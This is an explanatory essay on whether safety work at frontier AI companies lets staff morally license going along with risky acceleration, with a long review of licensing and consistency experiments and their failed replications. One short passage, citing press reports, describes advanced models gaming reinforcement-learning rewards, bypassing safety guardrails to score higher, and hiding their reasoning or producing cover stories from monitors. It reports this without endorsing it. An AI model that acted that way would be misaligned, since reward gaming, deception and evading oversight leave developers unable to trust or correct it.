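# Moral licensing from doing safety work at an organization that builds risky AI

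## The worry about safety work at AI companies

Moral licensing is a hypothesis from social psychology that a person who has done something good may then behave less morally than they otherwise would. The companies that build the most powerful AI systems also employ people to make those systems less dangerous, and many of those people regard fast progress as a danger in itself. The worry is that because they spend their days on something good, they come to accept their employer's acceleration of dangerous technology, or stop questioning it. Psychologists have run many experiments on licensing, but hardly any evidence comes from AI staff, so most claims about them are inferred from studies of other people.

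### Frontier companies and their safety staff

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are the best-known examples. Capabilities work makes AI systems more capable, whatever its effect on risk, through bigger training runs, better training methods and faster infrastructure. Safety work is meant to make the systems less dangerous. It includes alignment research (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), tests for dangerous abilities, and safeguards such as monitoring what a model does.

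Two commentators agree that sincere safety work can also help a company commercially. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay by a critic of the companies, argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into more useful products, and that research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi, a more sympathetic commentator, expects that companies that moved resources into alignment would see wider adoption and more sales. Both are opinions, and neither includes measurements.

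Some safety researchers at AI companies worry that AI development may outpace their work. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As thezvi points out, it asks for preparation, not a slowdown now, and Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. The signatories' comments, which *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces from the public list, are more direct. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to head off new risks and will at some point hit problems that need more time. Zachary Kenton, who leads an oversight team at Google, called oversight a tractable problem that still lacks research and time. Michael Tontchev, who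 leads Meta's platform for safety evaluations, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and thought the means of controlling it were not on track. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic also signed, although he did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet.

By November the complaints had become more technical. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. One problem they described comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. More capable models get better at gaming the rewards, and they may bypass safety guardrails if cheating earns a higher score. Another problem concerns monitoring. Researchers used to watch for dangerous logic by having models write out their reasoning, but the sources said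 that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or produce a cover story. Anthropic's alignment lead had already written in September that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Mills's sources are mostly anonymous, so her article is good evidence that the alarm exists but doesn't reliably show how many people share it.

Moral licensing involves a lapse by a person's own standards, so the worry depends on what staff believe about acceleration. A researcher who thinks acceleration is harmless commits no such lapse by going along with it. The worry applies to people who think it is dangerous, or who would think so if they considered it honestly.

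### Moral licensing and moral consistency

*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces moral licensing with the example of someone who spends the day volunteering and then drops litter on the way home, as if the volunteering had given them permission. Experimenters have reported the same pattern in cheating, charitable giving, cooperation and hiring, though many recent attempts to repeat the findings have failed.

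*Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective* quotes a widely used definition of moral licensing by the psychologists Anna Merritt, Daniel Effron and Benoît Monin, in which good deeds free people to do things "they would otherwise avoid for fear of feeling or appearing immoral". People may license themselves because they have proved their goodness to themselves, or because they have shown it to other people and can risk a small lapse without losing their good name. Theorists also disagree about whether the good deed makes up for the lapse or changes how the lapse looks.

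Moral consistency, the opposite of moral licensing, is an older idea. It holds that a good deed makes further good deeds more likely, because people want their actions to be consistent with each other and with how they see themselves. For example, someone who has spent a day volunteering picks up someone else's litter on the way home. At an AI company, moral consistency predicts that safety work should make a researcher more willing to object to reckless speed. A good deed alone doesn't determine which effect will follow, and the worry about safety work rests on the unstated assumption that it will be licensing.

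### Three links

The worry is a chain of three claims:

1. Safety work raises a person's moral standing, in their own eyes or in other people's.
2. That standing lowers their resistance to the company's acceleration.
3. The lost resistance would have made a difference.

Each of the three links can fail while the others hold. Someone who gave each link a 50% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole chain a one in eight chance.

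In the experiments that Rotella and colleagues pooled, people did a good deed, said they intended to do one, or recalled one from the past, whereas safety work is a salaried job that may last for years. Some researchers surely feel that the work makes them good people. Others may see it as an interesting, well-paid technical job, or doubt that it helps at all, so they have little moral standing to draw on. Researchers who feel good about their work can still lack a good reputation, for instance where colleagues regard the safety team as an obstacle.

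An employee can resist by arguing against a training run, declining a project, pressing for a delay, resigning, or speaking in public. Acquiescence means not doing these things when the person would otherwise have tried them. Most licensing experiments bear on acquiescence only indirectly, because they measure things like donations, cheating and hiring choices. Rotella and colleagues also expect only modest lapses, and remark that people will not steal a car after giving to charity. An employee's acquiescence may resemble a modest lapse, since keeping quiet in a meeting is easy and can have an innocent explanation. But it may also help to build a technology that might kill people, which is far graver than littering. It is an open question whether employees weigh their conduct or its consequences, and if they weigh the consequences, the expectation of modest lapses counts against the worry.

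Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that resistance often works, and that pressure on the companies, including loud objections from their own staff, has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. He thinks this is because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that staff who conclude they are working for the bad guys will leave and put off new recruits. Wiblin is campaigning for more such pressure, so he isn't a neutral source, but his explanation is plausible for firms that compete hard for a small pool of talent.

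The race between companies weakens his argument. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described leaders who increasingly accept that a slowdown may be necessary, while competition keeps any single lab from slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by continuing whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if they all held back. If the companies are in that position, one more objector at one company changes little, and staying silent because of moral licensing does little harm. But the companies do have some room to slow down. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills does not report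 that staff pressure caused either step, and several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Staff can also press their employer to support coordination between companies, so that no company has to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July statement.

### Researchers, colleagues and the public

Safety work might license three different parties, and the evidence for each is different.

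The worry is mainly that safety researchers' own good deeds would make it easier for them to go along with their company's risky work. Psychologists call this self-licensing and have studied it far more than any other kind of moral licensing.

A capabilities engineer who has never done safety work might still feel that the company's safety team makes the whole enterprise respectable, and so might the chief executive. This is vicarious licensing, in which the good deeds of a person's group or employer stand in for their own. Rotella and colleagues deliberately excluded such studies from their analysis, so their results don't measure it directly. People may also excuse each other, which is called observer-licensing. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* reviews findings that observers condemn a hit-and-run or an affair less when they know the culprit previously did something good, such as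 helping the homeless, and that subordinates tolerate abusive supervisors better when those supervisors have acted morally before. A safety researcher might similarly forgive leaders a reckless decision because they once made a careful one. Research on observer-licensing is relatively scarce, and applying it to AI companies is an inference.

The public can also give a company too much credit. When a company causes this by misleading people, it is usually called safety-washing. The essay *Beware safety-washing* defines the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when this is not so. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", and the standard example of greenwashing is a hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment and saves on laundry. An AI company might choose whichever approach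 to safety is most convenient, or talk about "safety" when it means that a chatbot avoids offensive language. It might also build up a safety team and feature it in the media without giving it much power. One of the harms the essay lists is that people take jobs at a harmful company because they do not know about the harm.

Safety-washing and licensing can occur together, but they differ in whether anyone is deceived. Safety-washing leaves someone outside the company with a false belief, while licensing can happen without any deception. A sincere researcher may do excellent work, and the public may be well informed about it, yet the researcher may still object less than they would have in another job. The same safety team could both serve as publicity for the company and reassure its own members, but evidence that it serves as publicity would not show that it reassures them.

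Licensing is also a claim about psychology, and it does not by itself show that taking such a job is wrong. A researcher whose resistance has weakened may still prevent more harm through their work than they would have by objecting, particularly if whoever would otherwise hold the post cares less about safety. Taking the job could also be wrong even if licensing did not occur. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* bases its case on matters such as commercialisation and competitive pressure, and those arguments do not depend on moral licensing.

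### Reading the experiments

The littering volunteer alone is not proof of licensing, because they might have littered anyway. Experimenters therefore randomly assign people to do either a good deed or a neutral task, so that the two groups are otherwise similar. Licensing means that the good-deed group then behaves worse than the control group, and consistency means that it behaves better. Nobody randomly assigns people to AI safety jobs, and those who choose them already differ from other people, which is one reason why a simple comparison of safety staff with their colleagues cannot show whether the work causes licensing.

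An effect size states how far apart the two groups are. Researchers take the difference between the averages and divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

*d* = (control group's average − good-deed group's average) / standard deviation

Suppose that the control group gives $5.00 to charity on average, the good-deed group gives $4.40, and the standard deviation is $2.00. Then *d* is 0.60 / 2.00, or 0.30. If donations follow a bell curve, about 62 percent of the control group would give more than the average member of the good-deed group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. This is a real difference across many people, but it predicts little about any one person. Positive values of *d* indicate licensing, and negative values indicate consistency. Some papers report *g*, which corrects for *d*'s tendency to be too high in small samples.

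A replication repeats an earlier study with new participants to see whether the result recurs. A small replication can miss a real effect by chance, so a failed replication is stronger evidence against the effect when the sample is large. A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many studies into one estimate, which is useful only if the studies it includes are representative of all those conducted.

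Null results often go unpublished, because journals publish positive results more readily and researchers may not bother to write up null ones. This is called publication bias. If twenty laboratories test an effect that does not exist, about one of them will probably get a statistically significant result by chance, and a reader who sees only that paper will believe in the effect. Analysts can search for unpublished data, as Rotella and colleagues did through mailing lists and conference programmes, or estimate statistically how much is missing. Registered reports avoid the problem because reviewers accept a study's plan before anyone collects the data, and the journal then publishes the result whether it is positive or null.

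## How a good deed could license a later lapse

The theories of licensing are easiest to compare on a single decision. Suppose Ruth, a researcher, has spent three years at a frontier company building tests for dangerous abilities in new models. The company wants to release a model on Thursday and needs her approval. Her tests have found nothing alarming so far, but the longest one needs another three weeks. A competitor has just announced a model, Ruth's colleagues are keen to ship, and Ruth believes the whole industry is moving dangerously fast. Licensing predicts that her three years of safety work make her more likely to approve the release than if she had the same beliefs and job but no such record, while consistency predicts that they make her less likely to.

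*Psychological License* (Miller and Effron, 2010) describes licensed people as those who feel able to act without discrediting themselves. Feeling licensed doesn't give them a motive, but two people with the same wishes and attitudes can act differently because only one of them feels licensed. Ruth already has reasons to sign: she likes her colleagues and doesn't want to be the person who held up the launch. The thought that signing would be careless, or look careless, holds her back. The theories of licensing are attempts to explain how her record could weaken that thought.

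### Credits and credentials

Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, distinguish two models by whether the good deed changes the meaning of the later act.

The credit model compares morality to a bank account, in which good deeds are deposits and bad deeds are withdrawals. People know that what they are about to do is bad, but they feel entitled to do it as long as earlier good deeds of similar size cover it. Ruth would think that three weeks of missing tests is a real gap and that signing is wrong, but she would also think of the launches she has made safer and conclude that she has earned an exception. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) likens moral credits to carbon offsets. Someone who buys an offset before harming the environment may come out neutral on paper, but the act does just as much harm. Credits can also run out, and other people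 may then judge the same misdeed more harshly.

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller proposed the credential model in 2001, after finding that people who had just had a chance to show they were not prejudiced were more willing to state preferences that could sound prejudiced. The model starts from the fact that many acts have more than one possible explanation. A manager who fires a Black employee might be racist, or the employee might be bad at the job. If the manager has a record of fairness, that record makes the racist explanation less plausible, and the manager can act, confident that the innocent one will prevail.

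An early release likewise has two possible explanations. Ruth may be giving in to pressure, or she may have judged correctly that the last test would add little. Her record makes the second explanation seem more likely, both to her and to others, because someone who has spent three years looking for dangers ought to notice one. The early release then no longer looks like a lapse, so she doesn't need her past good deeds to offset it.

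Xiao and colleagues illustrate credentials with an observation about restaurants with dress codes. Staff were more likely to turn away a Black couple who broke the code if they had already turned away a White couple for the same reason. The earlier refusal presumably made them confident that they were applying the rule fairly. Similarly, if Ruth had delayed a release last spring, remembering it could make her confident that she says no when it matters.

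Acquiescence can mean accepting the employer's acceleration or ceasing to question it, and the two models roughly match these forms. In the credits model, Ruth accepts the acceleration even though it still bothers her, while in the credentials model it has stopped bothering her. Merritt and colleagues derive several predictions that could distinguish the models, and the following applies them to Ruth.

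| | Credits | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| How the early release looks to her | As wrong as it would without her record | Less wrong, or not wrong at all |
| How she feels about herself after signing | Worse, because she has used up some credit | No worse |
| How many early releases she could approve | A limited number | Any number, as long as her record helps to explain each one |

When Merritt and colleagues proposed these tests, most of the existing data fitted both models. They thought it misguided to try to choose one model over the other, because the two processes could work in different situations or at the same time.

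The limit on credits may matter little for someone who keeps doing good deeds. If Ruth earns more credit every working day, she could have enough to license a small lapse at every release. This assumes that she sees an ordinary working day as a good deed, and after three years she may see it as just work.

A good deed that someone only plans to do can also license a lapse. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues review, Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar let people choose a free film from a list of highbrow and lowbrow titles. Participants who expected to choose again a week later picked a lowbrow film more often than those who expected to choose only once, perhaps because they meant to pick something worthier next time. Ruth could similarly approve this model early while promising herself that she'll take the full three weeks for the next one. But choosing a film is barely a moral matter, so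 the experiment is weak evidence about a decision like hers.

People may also collect credentials before they need them. In another study in the same review, participants knew they would have to choose between a Black and a White job applicant the next day. When the White applicant was better qualified, they labelled more of a set of ambiguous behaviours as racist, as if to establish their sensitivity to racism in advance. If Ruth already expects to sign on Thursday, she might object unusually sternly to something smaller on Tuesday, and her colleagues would probably take it as a sign of vigilance.

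A licence can also help someone make the right decision. Merritt and colleagues give the example of a medical team that can treat only one of two equally sick patients and could freeze for fear of doing wrong. Suppose that Ruth's last test would add almost nothing. A newcomer might insist on it anyway to avoid seeming reckless, whereas Ruth's credentials would let her skip it, which would be the better choice. So we can't tell from her signature alone that licensing did any harm.

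### Ambiguous and blatant lapses

Moral credentials work by settling how to interpret an act, so they should work best when the act is ambiguous and the earlier good deed is relevant to it. Moral credits don't depend on interpretation, so they could excuse an act that is plainly wrong, even one unrelated to the good deed.

In *Letting people off the hook*, Effron and Monin (2010) tested this on observers. In an example Merritt and colleagues describe, participants read about an executive who had promoted five White employees and passed over two Black ones. In the ambiguous version, he said he had based his decisions on competence, and in the blatant version, he suggested that African-Americans make poor managers. Some participants also learned that the executive had done admirable things, either in the same domain, such as fighting to recruit more minority staff, or in a different one.

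The man's good deeds softened participants' judgement of his wrongdoing unless the wrong was blatant and in the same domain as those deeds, which made him look like a hypocrite. If the act was ambiguous and in the same domain, participants condemned him less because they no longer interpreted it as discrimination, as the credentials explanation predicts. If the domains differed, they excused him while still acknowledging that he had done wrong, which fits the credits explanation.

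Ruth's good deeds and her possible lapse are in the same domain, AI safety. While the last test is unfinished, the decision is ambiguous and her credentials should be at their strongest. If the finished test showed that the model can help people carry out serious cyberattacks, and the company's rules forbade releasing such a model, nobody could mistake her signature for sound technical judgement. Her three years of safety work would then make it look more hypocritical than a signature from someone in sales.

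Participants in the experiment judged an executive rather than making a decision themselves, and later results give the theory little support. Xiao and colleagues found no evidence that credentials work better within a domain than across domains. But they had not planned their sample to test this, and they found no consistent credential effect, so there was little for a matching domain to strengthen. Rotella and colleagues' meta-analysis did not find that ambiguity changed the size of the licensing effect. So the prediction that an ambiguous release is especially easy to license follows reasonably from the credential model but is not an established finding.

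### Self-image and reputation

Ruth's record could matter because of what she concludes from it about herself or what her colleagues conclude about her. This distinction is independent of the previous one, since a person can have either credits or credentials in their own eyes or in other people's.

According to the self-image account, a good deed makes people feel more moral, and they then relax because they have less to prove to themselves. *The Moral Self-Image Scale* (2015) reports a study that seems to support the first step. Participants who recalled their own moral behaviour came to see themselves as more moral, and those who recalled immoral behaviour came to see themselves as less so. Their general self-esteem and the importance they attached to being moral did not change.

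The evidence that feeling moral leads people to behave worse is weaker. *The positive effect of moral self-concept on fraudulent behavior* (2025) points out that few studies have measured how moral people think they are, and most have inferred it from what participants had just done. Khan and Dhar did measure it, and found that participants rated themselves as more compassionate and helpful after imagining a good deed. This change statistically accounted for their greater preference for a luxury over a necessity. Monin and Miller found licensing even when the people watching the second decision knew nothing about the first, which suggests that reputation isn't the whole explanation. Merritt and colleagues caution that even in private, people may imagine how others would respond if they knew.

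On the reputation account, being good all the time is hard, and people with a good name can ease off a little because others will judge a small lapse leniently. Suppose Ruth's company collected approvals anonymously. Her record should affect her decision as much as before if licensing works through self-image, but less or not at all if it works through reputation, because there would be nobody to excuse her. Rotella and colleagues found stronger licensing in studies where someone observed the participants, and they favour the reputation account.

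On this account, the lapses that follow a good deed should be modest, meaning that they reveal no more about a person's character than the good deed did. Three years of unremarkable testing may reveal less about a researcher than signing off on one model that later causes harm. If Ruth foresees this, concern for her reputation would make her careful.

How far Ruth's record licenses a later lapse depends largely on whose opinion she cares about. In studies that Merritt and colleagues review, observers were less willing to license someone when the observers' own group stood to suffer. For example, when a speaker began an offensive remark with "I'm not racist", White participants thought him marginally less racist, while Black participants thought him significantly more racist. By analogy, colleagues who want the launch may be more easily reassured by Ruth's record than members of the public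 who would bear the risk. She may also overestimate how forgiving either group will be.

### Why she might refuse

Several older theories predict that Ruth's record makes her more likely to refuse. According to self-perception theory, people learn what they are like partly by observing their own behaviour. After three years of careful work, Ruth can infer that she is a careful person and act accordingly. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it uncomfortable when their actions clash with their beliefs or with each other. Signing early would clash with everything Ruth has done at the company, and she can avoid the discomfort by refusing. But people can also remove a clash by changing a belief, so Ruth could instead sign and decide that the last test had never been important.

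In the foot-in-the-door effect, people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Labels strengthen the effect, and Merritt and colleagues cite several studies in which people whom the experimenters called helpful after they agreed to a small favour were more likely to agree to a big one. In a classic experiment with fifth graders, children who repeatedly heard that they were tidy littered less than those who heard that they ought to be. Ruth's job title is a label of this kind. If everyone calls her a safety researcher, she may be reluctant to fall short of what the title implies.

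However, the foot-in-the-door effect is about saying yes to requests, and the request to Ruth comes from people who want to ship. If she has already agreed to shorten one test and to skip a repeat of another, the effect should lead her to agree to this too. Wanting to be consistent would make her cautious only if she sees her past as a record of caution, and if she sees it as a record of being a helpful colleague, she may sign to stay consistent, with no licensing involved.

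An experiment on scientists gives some reason to doubt that reminding people of their principles is enough to prevent lapses. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers’ use of questionable research practices* (2019) describes a writing exercise that encouraged researchers to think of themselves as morally conscientious, in the hope that they would then reject dubious shortcuts in their work. They were no less willing to take the shortcuts than a control group, and the exercise made them, particularly the women, more inclined to rationalise shortcuts they might take. A stronger ethical self-image may have helped them excuse the shortcuts, much as a moral credential would. But the experiment is not a clear case of licensing, because the exercise did not make participants more willing to take the shortcuts and the control group had also written about ethical norms. It is still closer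 to Ruth's situation than most experiments, because the participants were professionals judging conduct in their own field.

### What might tip the balance

Since both patterns are plausible, psychologists have looked for conditions that decide between them. One proposed condition is how abstractly people think about the good deed. Paul Conway and Johanna Peetz first varied how long ago the deed had happened, and found that recalling one from more than a year earlier led to consistency. In a further study, described in *When does feeling moral actually make you a better person?* (2012), they had participants recall moral or immoral actions either concretely or abstractly, then measured participants' willingness to give real money to charity. Abstract recall led to consistency, while concrete recall led people to compensate, giving less after recalling good behaviour and more after recalling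 bad. Conway and Peetz suggest that abstract thoughts raise questions of identity ("I am someone who protects people"), whereas concrete ones prompt people to regulate their effort ("I ran forty tests last month, so I can ease off").

Ruth's work is mostly concrete tasks, so this theory would predict licensing when she is working through test reports and consistency when she thinks about why she took the job. But the licensing half of the result has not held up. FORRT's replication database entry for *When Does Feeling Moral Actually Make You a Better Person?* lists one replication, a registered study by Martuza and Kim (2024), and records it as failed. They found positive consistency and no evidence of compensation. Because their study was registered, it deserves more weight than the original.

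Whether a good deed licenses a later lapse may also depend on its cost. *Paying to Be Nice* (Gneezy, Imas and colleagues, 2012) argues that people who do a costly good deed take it as a sign that they are generous, and then act accordingly. A good deed that costs nothing is little evidence of generosity, so it is less likely to lead to consistent behavior and may even produce licensing. A laboratory experiment and a large field experiment both supported this account. Scientific American's *A Moral Paradox* contrasts attaching your name to somebody else's donation with paying for the donation yourself.

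Safety work takes years of effort, but Ruth also earns a good salary for it, so whether it counts as a sacrifice depends on what she gave up. She has strong evidence that she cares about safety if she turned down a better-paid job to join the safety team, but much weaker evidence if the safety team made the best offer. Colleagues who have never done safety work, but enjoy belonging to a company known for it, resemble the people who put their names to someone else's donation. On this theory, they would be more likely to show licensing.

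One proposal from research on motivation is that the effect of a good deed depends on whether people see it as progress or as commitment. Merritt and colleagues illustrate this with a 2005 study by Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar that did not concern morality. Students wanted to study more when they saw the studying they had done as a sign of their commitment to a good grade, but turned to other goals, such as socialising, when they saw it as progress towards the grade. Ruth could see her finished tests as proof that safety matters to her and insist on the last one, or she could see them as most of the job done and feel that the model is safe enough. A dashboard that shows 90 percent of the tests complete would presumably encourage the second view.

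How much people care about a goal may influence which view they take. In a study of Democrats by Effron and colleagues, participants voiced support for either Barack Obama or John Kerry, then divided money between an organisation serving a White community and one serving a Black community. Participants who scored higher on a measure of prejudice gave more to the White organisation after supporting Obama than after supporting Kerry, a licensing effect. Those who scored lower gave somewhat more to the Black organisation after supporting Obama, though this effect was only marginally significant. If low prejudice reflects commitment to equality, as Merritt and colleagues suggest, the most committed people were the least prone to licensing. The worry about safety work would then apply less to a researcher like Ruth than to a colleague who is only mildly concerned about AI risk, though that colleague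 was probably less inclined to object to begin with.

Effron and Conway (2015), in *When virtue leads to villainy*, likewise expect licensing mainly when people see a good deed as evidence that they are not immoral, but not as a sign that morality is central to who they are. They add that people can license themselves by reflecting on bad things they chose not to do. A researcher who thinks "at least I don't build the dangerous parts" would fit this account better than one who has organised her life around making AI safe.

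How Ruth reasons about right and wrong may also matter. The three studies in *Rules or Consequences?* support the view that people who judge acts by their outcomes tend to balance good against bad, while people who follow rules tend to act consistently. If Ruth's rule is that no model ships before its tests finish, her record gives her no reason to break it. If she adds up risks instead, she may reason that she has already reduced the danger by more than one early release could increase it. That argument would be appealing but poor, because her earlier work is done whether or not she signs.

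The evidence for all these conditions is limited because, as *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, a 2016 review, notes, many studies had no neutral group. Suppose that people who recall a good deed then give $3 to charity on average, and people who recall a bad deed give $4. If a neutral group would have given $4, the good deed reduced giving, which is licensing. If a neutral group would have given $3, the good deed had no effect and the bad deed made people compensate. Without a neutral group, researchers can't tell which happened. The review also found almost no single study in which one condition produced clear licensing and another produced clear consistency, which a theory of what determines the outcome needs to show. *Influences of past moral behavior* (Ferguson, 2024) still found no clear answer to when each pattern occurs.

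On most of these theories, Ruth's years of safety work and its place in her identity make her more likely to act consistently. But consistency can restrain her only if she sees that the early release conflicts with her values. The 2016 review concludes that licensing becomes less likely when the second act blatantly threatens an identity that the person cherishes, and losing three weeks of testing may not feel like such a threat. If credentials work as the model proposes, they would change how she sees the release itself. A researcher who would never knowingly approve a dangerous model could still approve this one because her record had convinced her that she would recognise the danger.

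## The original experiments and the attempts to repeat them

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) based the credential model on three experiments with Princeton undergraduates. Other psychologists have since repeated two of these experiments and several well-known later ones, and most of the repeats found no licensing. The participants were students or members of the public, so any conclusion about AI staff from these experiments is an inference.

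A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea in a new way. A failed direct replication is stronger evidence against the original finding than a failed conceptual one, which may have failed because the new test was poor.

### Rejecting sexist statements

In the first experiment, an experimenter approached 202 students on campus and asked them to fill in an anonymous two-page survey. For two of the three groups, it began with five statements to mark right or wrong, such as that women are better off at home taking care of the children. One group read statements about "most women", the other read the same statements about "some women", and the third group saw no statements. Claims about most women are easier to reject, and the students who read them rejected 4.2 of the five on average, compared with 2.5 in the "some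 women" group. They had therefore done more to show that they weren't sexist.

Everyone then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited men or women better on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favoured men. Men who had judged the "most women" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged the "some women" statements and 4.6 for men who had seen none. Women averaged 4.3 or 4.4 in every group. Monin and Miller had not predicted this difference between the sexes. They suggested that the statements had insulted the women, some of whom said they were annoyed.

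Merely reading sexist statements might have made the men more sexist. To check this, the experimenters had 39 other men rate how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting them. The wording made no difference to what these men said about the job. So rejecting the statements does seem to have mattered for the first group, although only 56 men took part in the comparison between the two wordings.

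*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated that comparison with 3,134 people from 20 universities in the United States and Canada and an online panel. The "most women" group averaged 4.44 and the "some women" group 4.31, and this time the gap was the same for men and women. Xiao and colleagues give the effect as *d* = 0.14, compared with 0.87 for men and 0.10 for women in the original. If the answers followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.87 would put the average person with credentials above 81 percent of those without them, and an effect of 0.14 above only 56 percent. The effect was significant in about one in seven of the individual samples, roughly what one would expect when the effect is this small and most samples have fewer than 200 people.

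This is the best direct evidence for the credential effect. The sample was very large, and the difference went in the direction that Monin and Miller originally predicted for everyone. But Ebersole and colleagues left out the group that saw no statements, so the difference could instead have come from people who had just agreed that some women "are not really smart" and made up for it by being especially fair about the job. Credentials also did not affect how strongly participants agreed that women are as able as men to do any kind of job.

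### Hiring the best candidate

In the second experiment, 132 students chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the best, having the highest grades and an economics degree from a prestigious college. This applicant was a White woman or a Black man for some students and a White man for the control group, while the other four were always White men. The students then answered either the cement-company question or a similar question about race, in which they imagined being the police chief of a rural town. The town had always been White, officers told racist jokes, and a Black patrolman had quit within a year. The students said whether the next vacancy was better suited to one ethnicity.

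Students given the chance to hire the woman or the Black man then leaned further towards a male or White recruit, averaging 4.8 compared with 4.4 in the control group. Xiao and colleagues calculate an effect of *d* = 0.44, or 0.59 excluding those who had passed over the star applicant. Both women and men showed the effect.

The good deed in this experiment was tiny. Monin and Miller acknowledge that choosing the woman was weak evidence of a student's attitudes, because she was so much better qualified that rejecting her would have been self-defeating. They compare the students to organisations that advertise a few minority hires as proof of their fairness. If such a small deed were enough to give people a licence, Ruth's three years of testing for dangerous abilities ought to give her a very strong one.

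Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment as a registered report, with Americans recruited online. After exclusions, they had 932 participants, about a third of them in two extra groups that tested whether credentials carry over between racism and sexism. In the police scenario, the credentials made almost no difference, with *d* between 0.02 and 0.08 depending on whom the analysis included. In the cement-company scenario, *d* was between −0.38 and −0.50. People who'd had the chance to hire a woman were less inclined than the control group to favour a man for the second job, so they showed moral consistency. In *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, Chambers (2024) endorsed the finished study on behalf of the platform that had reviewed it.

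The replication may have failed because Americans are less prejudiced than they were in 2001. Credentials can't make participants more willing to reveal awkward preferences they no longer have. But the control group in the new study favoured men and Whites more than the original control group did. Licensing may also need an audience, which an online survey lacks. Xiao and colleagues reply that the lack of an audience should have affected both scenarios in the same way, whereas one showed no effect and the other showed a sizeable reversal.

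They find a different explanation, suggested by a reviewer, more plausible. Participants agreed much more strongly that Black people are as able as Whites to do any job than that women are as able as men, so choosing the Black applicant may have seemed unremarkable. Choosing the woman may have made participants think of preferential hiring, which is controversial, and then want to show that they didn't take sex into account. The students in 2001 might have felt that they were choosing the best applicant despite her sex, while people two decades later might have worried that they seemed to be choosing her because of it. The researchers had no data to test this.

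The hiring task may also have failed to give anyone a credential. A reviewer for Peer Community In Registered Reports had objected beforehand that hiring the best person for a job isn't anti-racist just because that person is Black. Xiao and colleagues therefore added questions at the end of the survey. Participants rated how likely someone was to be racist, from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely). The average was 1.38 for someone who hired the Black star applicant and 1.99 for someone who hired one of the others. Participants also thought a person who hired him was slightly less likely to be sexist. So people recognise the credential when asked about it, but they may not think about it while filling in a form. A safety researcher who is busy debugging a test may likewise not feel particularly virtuous, even if outsiders admire the work.

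In their third experiment, Monin and Miller tried to separate self-image from reputation. After some students had chosen a Black applicant for one experimenter, a second experimenter asked them to fill in his own questionnaire, which contained the police question. The students believed he would never see their first answers. They averaged 4.8 on the police question, compared with 4.9 for students who gave both sets of answers to one experimenter and 4.2 for students without credentials. The result seems to favour self-image, but with only 30 students, around ten in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two audiences.

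The replication by Xiao and colleagues also provides weak evidence against the reputation account. They expected people who cared more about their reputation to be more reluctant to state a dubious preference, and credentials to reduce that reluctance. In the police scenario, those people were instead more willing to favour a White recruit, whether or not they had credentials. The evidence is weak because this part of the study was exploratory.

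### Writing about one's good qualities

In experiments by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), participants wrote about their own character instead of doing a good deed. The theory was that people try to keep their sense of moral worth fairly steady, relaxing when it is high (licensing) and making amends when it is low (moral cleansing).

The participants believed they were in a study of handwriting. They copied nine words, which were positive traits (such as "caring"), negative traits or neutral terms, and then used them in a short story about themselves. In one experiment, the participants could then pledge money to a charity. In another, they imagined managing a factory in an industry where all firms had agreed to run costly pollution filters 60 percent of the time, and said how often they would run theirs.

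In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) calculated licensing effects of 0.62 for the donations and 0.59 for the filters by comparing the positive-trait group with the neutral one. But each group had only 14 to 17 people, and the confidence intervals ran from about −0.1 to 1.3, so the data were reasonably compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one.

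Blanken and colleagues tried three times to repeat the results using the original questionnaire. They gave the donation version to 105 Dutch students, the factory version to 150 more, and both versions to 940 Americans online. The two student samples each had a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, and the American sample had the same chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.26.

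None of the three attempts found licensing. In the American sample, people who had written about their bad qualities gave more to charity than either of the other groups, while those who had written about their good qualities gave about as much as the neutral group. This pattern is moral cleansing, but it could have been mistaken for licensing if there had been no neutral group.

The writing task also worked badly. Between 44 and 56 percent of participants in each study wrote about somebody else or used the words to deny having the quality. Excluding them didn't produce licensing in either student sample, but a task that so many people get wrong is a poor way to change how they see themselves. When Blanken and colleagues combined their three studies with the two originals, they found no significant licensing. They conclude that the theory may still be correct but that this method gives it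 too little support.

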